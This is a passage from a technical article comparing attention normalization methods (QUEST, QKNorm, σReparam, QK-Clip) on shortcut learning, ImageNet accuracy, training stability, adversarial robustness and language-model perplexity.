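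Normalizing the keys doesn't hide a token's length, because every token contains a class code whose entries add up to 1, and this sum can serve as a fixed reference. Suppose $W_K$ copies the ten real-valued entries into the key and adds one more entry, equal to 3 times the sum of the class code. For an ordinary token, whose real-valued part has a squared length of about 10, that entry is $3/\sqrt{9+10} = 0.69$ after normalization. For an answer token with a squared length of 100, it is $3/\sqrt{9+100} = 0.29$. A query of length 15 that points in the negative direction of this entry scores the answer token 6 higher than an ordinary token. The key's direction now encodes the token's length, and this works for both biased and unbiased answers. The example uses raw tokens. With layer-normalized tokens, the class code is a noisier reference, but the position vectors can replace it.

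Two more observations count against the explanation. If QKNorm models lacked only the length, they should still have learned $b$, which is a direction, and ended up with the shortcut instead of staying at chance. And with 20 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly still lets the later layers guess the most frequent class, which is right about 21% of the time, but the model's accuracy was only 10%. Unless the sequences were much longer, something more basic than missing information seems to have gone wrong.

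That leaves optimization and the initial scale. The paper doesn't give the starting values of the QKNorm scales. If $c$ starts at 1, a query perfectly aligned with the answer's key and perpendicular to the other 19 keys gives the answer a weight of only 0.125. For the weight to reach 0.955, $c$ must rise to 6. AdamW typically changes a single parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so this takes around 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The query in QUEST can lengthen much faster because each of its 20 entries depends on 20 weights that all change at once. If the [CLS] vector has gone through layer normalization, the query's length can change by up to about 70 times the learning rate per step, so the same increase could take fewer than 100 steps.

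The effect of starting the learned gain at 1 also depends on the type of normalization. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for small language models, starts its gain at 1 too, but it divides each vector by its root mean square, which leaves a vector of length $\sqrt d$. With 20 dimensions, this allows logits of up to 20, compared with 1 for unit vectors. Logits as large as 20 could saturate the softmax from the beginning, while a limit of 1 could keep attention almost uniform for a long time.

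A slowly changing scale still seems unlikely to explain the failure by itself. At the highest learning rate in the grid, 0.01, $c$ could get from 1 to 6 in about 500 steps, and QKNorm failed there as well. Weight decay on the scale can't be the whole reason either, since the grid included runs without it. A simple test would be to start $c$ at the query's length in QUEST and give it a higher learning rate. If QKNorm then succeeded about as often as QUEST, its almost complete failure would be an artifact of the setup.

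### Accuracy and stability on images

In real images the queries differ from patch to patch, so QUEST and QKNorm are no longer equivalent. Govindarajan and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer, on ImageNet three times with each variant. Four of the results fit into a grid of average accuracies (%):

| | Keys keep their lengths | Normalized keys |
|---|---|---|
| Queries keep their lengths | 72.6 (standard) | 73.4 (QUEST) |
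| Normalized queries | 72.7 (QNorm) | 72.5 (QKNorm, one scale per head) |

Normalising the keys raised accuracy by 0.7 points when the queries kept their lengths, but had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy when the queries were normalised too. The standard deviation between runs was 0.10 to 0.16 points, so the gain is small but real. This result supports the argument that each query should set its own sharpness. It gives less support to the idea that the gain comes from interrupting the mutual growth of queries and keys, because QNorm also interrupts that growth and was barely better than standard attention. QKNorm with one scale per dimension had the lowest accuracy of the main variants, at 71.6% or 71.9% (two of the paper's tables disagree).

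In larger models, stability becomes an issue. The table shows accuracy (%) with DeiT, a standard recipe for training Vision Transformers on ImageNet, and with its more stable successor, DeiT-3:

| Model | Recipe, epochs | Standard | QKNorm, per dimension | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | DeiT, 200 | 79.6 | – | 80.2 |
| ViT-Base | DeiT, 100 | Crashed | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| ViT-Large | DeiT, 100 | Crashed | 72.5 | 74.9 |
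| ViT-Base | DeiT-3, 420 | 82.7 | – | 83.2 |
| ViT-Large | DeiT-3, 420 | 83.9 | – | 84.1 |
| ViT-Huge | DeiT-3, 420 | 83.2 | – | 83.4 |

The crashes reflect the training recipe as much as the attention formula. With the DeiT-3 recipe, standard attention trains at all three model sizes and comes within 0.5 points of QUEST. Zhai and colleagues also found in 2023 that a ViT-Base recipe converged at its default batch size of 2,048 but diverged at 1,024, the size that Govindarajan and colleagues used. QUEST does tolerate a wider range of settings. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, ViT-Small crashed with standard attention but trained normally with QUEST. Stability is a reason to normalize, but QKNorm is stable too, so the reason to prefer QUEST to QKNorm is accuracy.

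### Do the robustness tests measure shortcuts?

Only the toy task directly measures whether a model relies on a misleading cue. The other tests make the input harder, and a model can improve on them simply by being better overall.

In image segmentation, for example, where the model assigns every pixel to a category, QUEST raised the score of a model with a ViT-Tiny backbone from 37.3 to 38.9 on clean images and from 32.2 to 33.6 on corrupted ones. The model keeps 86% of its score under corruption with or without QUEST, so QUEST improved its performance without reducing the proportion lost to corruption.

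Adversarial attacks give somewhat stronger evidence. They alter an image slightly in order to make the model fail. These are ViT-Tiny's accuracies (%) under four of them:

| Images | Standard | QUEST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| FGSM attack | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD attack | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| SPSA attack | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| Auto attack | 26.6 | 27.3 |

The gain is three to four times as large under FGSM and SPSA as on clean images. Elliptical attention, a variant designed for robustness, scores 58.0% under SPSA, far above QUEST, but loses a point on clean images. Adding QUEST to elliptical attention raises both scores by about a point.

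ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, is probably the closest test of shortcut learning. With DeiT-3, ViT-Base improved on it from 34.8% to 37.6%, a much larger gain than on ordinary images, but ViT-Large gained only 0.4 points. A better score on difficult photographs also doesn't show which cue the model stopped using.

To test localization, Govindarajan and colleagues compared heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction with the labeled position of the object. The overlap score rose from 35.5 to 53.5, and the share of correctly marked pixels rose from 65% to 71%. But the overlap score mostly measures how much of the object the map covers, so a map that covers only a macaw's head gets a low score even though the head is a good reason to predict "macaw". Broad coverage helps when part of the object is hidden, as in the example with several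 birds, but it doesn't help in a retrieval task, where only one token is relevant.

### Language models give mixed results

On the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103, QUEST lowered perplexity by about 1% or less. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) A second group has since compared the same formulas, and its ranking is different. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, trained a model with 190 million parameters in each variant and tested it on text from the same collection:

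| Comparison | Standard | QKNorm | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajan and colleagues, 90M parameters | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Tao and colleagues, 190M parameters | 122.8 | 111.8 | 116.1 |

The two rows differ in training data and evaluation method, so only the order within each row is meaningful. QUEST beats standard attention in both rows, but normalizing queries and keys does better still in the second. Part of the reason may be that the QKNorm of Tao and colleagues, unlike the one in the toy task, normalizes a single vector spanning all twelve heads, so an individual head can still have long keys.

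Tao and colleagues also tested how standard attention uses these lengths. They exchanged the key lengths of tokens at the same position in different texts, without changing any directions. This raised the loss by 0.188, while exchanging query lengths raised it by only 0.017. The trained model therefore depended much more on key lengths, which QUEST removes, than on query lengths, which it keeps. This doesn't prove that QUEST loses anything, since a model trained without key lengths can learn to express a token's importance through direction. But it does show that long keys are often useful, whereas in the toy task they are only a fault.

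Robustness didn't improve in proportion either. When Tao and colleagues replaced 5% of the words with "AAA", perplexity rose by 56% for standard attention and by 59% for both QKNorm and QUEST. In their largest models, with 7 billion parameters, they hid a relevant sentence in unrelated text and measured how strongly attention favored it. The contrast was 0.272 with standard attention and 0.238 with QKNorm, so normalization slightly weakened attention to the relevant sentence. The experiment didn't include QUEST or measure whether the models answered correctly.

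### Limiting the weights or the logits

An older remedy, the σReparam method of Zhai and colleagues, replaces every weight matrix $W$ by $\widehat W = \gamma\,W/\sigma(W)$, where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Because $\gamma$ can take any value, the network can represent everything it could before, and only the course of training changes. Under the same simplified recipe, a ViT-Base reached 81.9% on ImageNet with $\gamma$ and 69.8% without it.

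σReparam makes training more stable, but it divides the whole matrix by one number and so preserves its proportions. If $W_K$ stretches $b$ three times as much as every other direction, $\widehat W_K$ does too. Biased answers keep their relative advantage in length, and nothing in the method steers the head towards the general rule.

Recent large language models mostly limit the logits through the queries and keys. According to Tao and colleagues, OLMo 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 use QKNorm. Gemma 2 used soft capping, which passes each logit through a function that levels off near a fixed limit. Kimi K2 introduced QK-Clip. *Controlling changes to attention logits* explains that, after each training step, QK-Clip compares a head's largest logit $S$ with a threshold $\tau$. If $S$ is larger, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ each. With $\tau = 100$ and $S = 400$, this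 halves both sets of weights and reduces the logits to a quarter. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes a system that switches normalization on only when a warning value crosses a threshold, then leaves it on for the rest of the run.

In *QK-Normed MLA*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared clipping and normalization in models with 400 million parameters. The normalized model averaged 46.3 on a set of language tasks, compared with 44.8 for the clipped model. At a deliberately excessive learning rate, the clipped model broke down after 884 steps, while the normalized one kept learning. At 7 billion parameters, however, Tao and colleagues found that QKNorm was no more accurate than standard attention, averaging 55.5% over eight tasks compared with 55.9% for standard attention.

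Neither group planted a misleading cue in the data, so their results don't show how these methods affect shortcuts. The toy task gives some reason to doubt that they prevent them. The idealized shortcut model from earlier puts 99.6% of its attention on a biased answer with a logit of 13, so Kimi K2's threshold of 100 would never take effect. If it did, it would shorten the effective attention direction $w$ without turning it, and the head would still favor the same tokens. Softer attention could strengthen the learning signal from neglected tokens, which might help indirectly. QKNorm also allows logits large enough for a shortcut. In a head with 128 dimensions and all gains at 1, the usual formula allows logits of up to $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$. With 20 tokens, one with that logit gets over 99.9% of the attention if the others have logits of 0.

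Large logits are also not a fault in themselves. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working language model, reaches logits of about 4,800, and that 26 to 28 of its heads have logits above 100. These heads attend to sinks, so clipping their logits would interfere with an intended function of the model.

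### Changing the formula or changing the data

Changing the training data alters the cue itself. This can work without a new attention formula, as Yu and colleagues showed by training dense retrievers on evenly distributed evidence, but someone has to know or suspect the cue to vary it. QUEST doesn't require that knowledge, and replacing standard attention with it takes a line or two of code.

The relative strength of the two remedies is unknown, because Govindarajan and colleagues kept the share of biased samples at about half and used one bias vector per dataset throughout. A small experiment could compare them by training standard attention and QUEST on datasets with 1, 5 and 25 bias vectors and counting how often each learns the general rule. If standard attention with 5 vectors did as well as QUEST with one, a modest amount of variety in the data would help as much as the new formula.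 The same runs would show whether combining the remedies works better than either alone, or whether QUEST makes no difference once the cue has lost its fixed direction.
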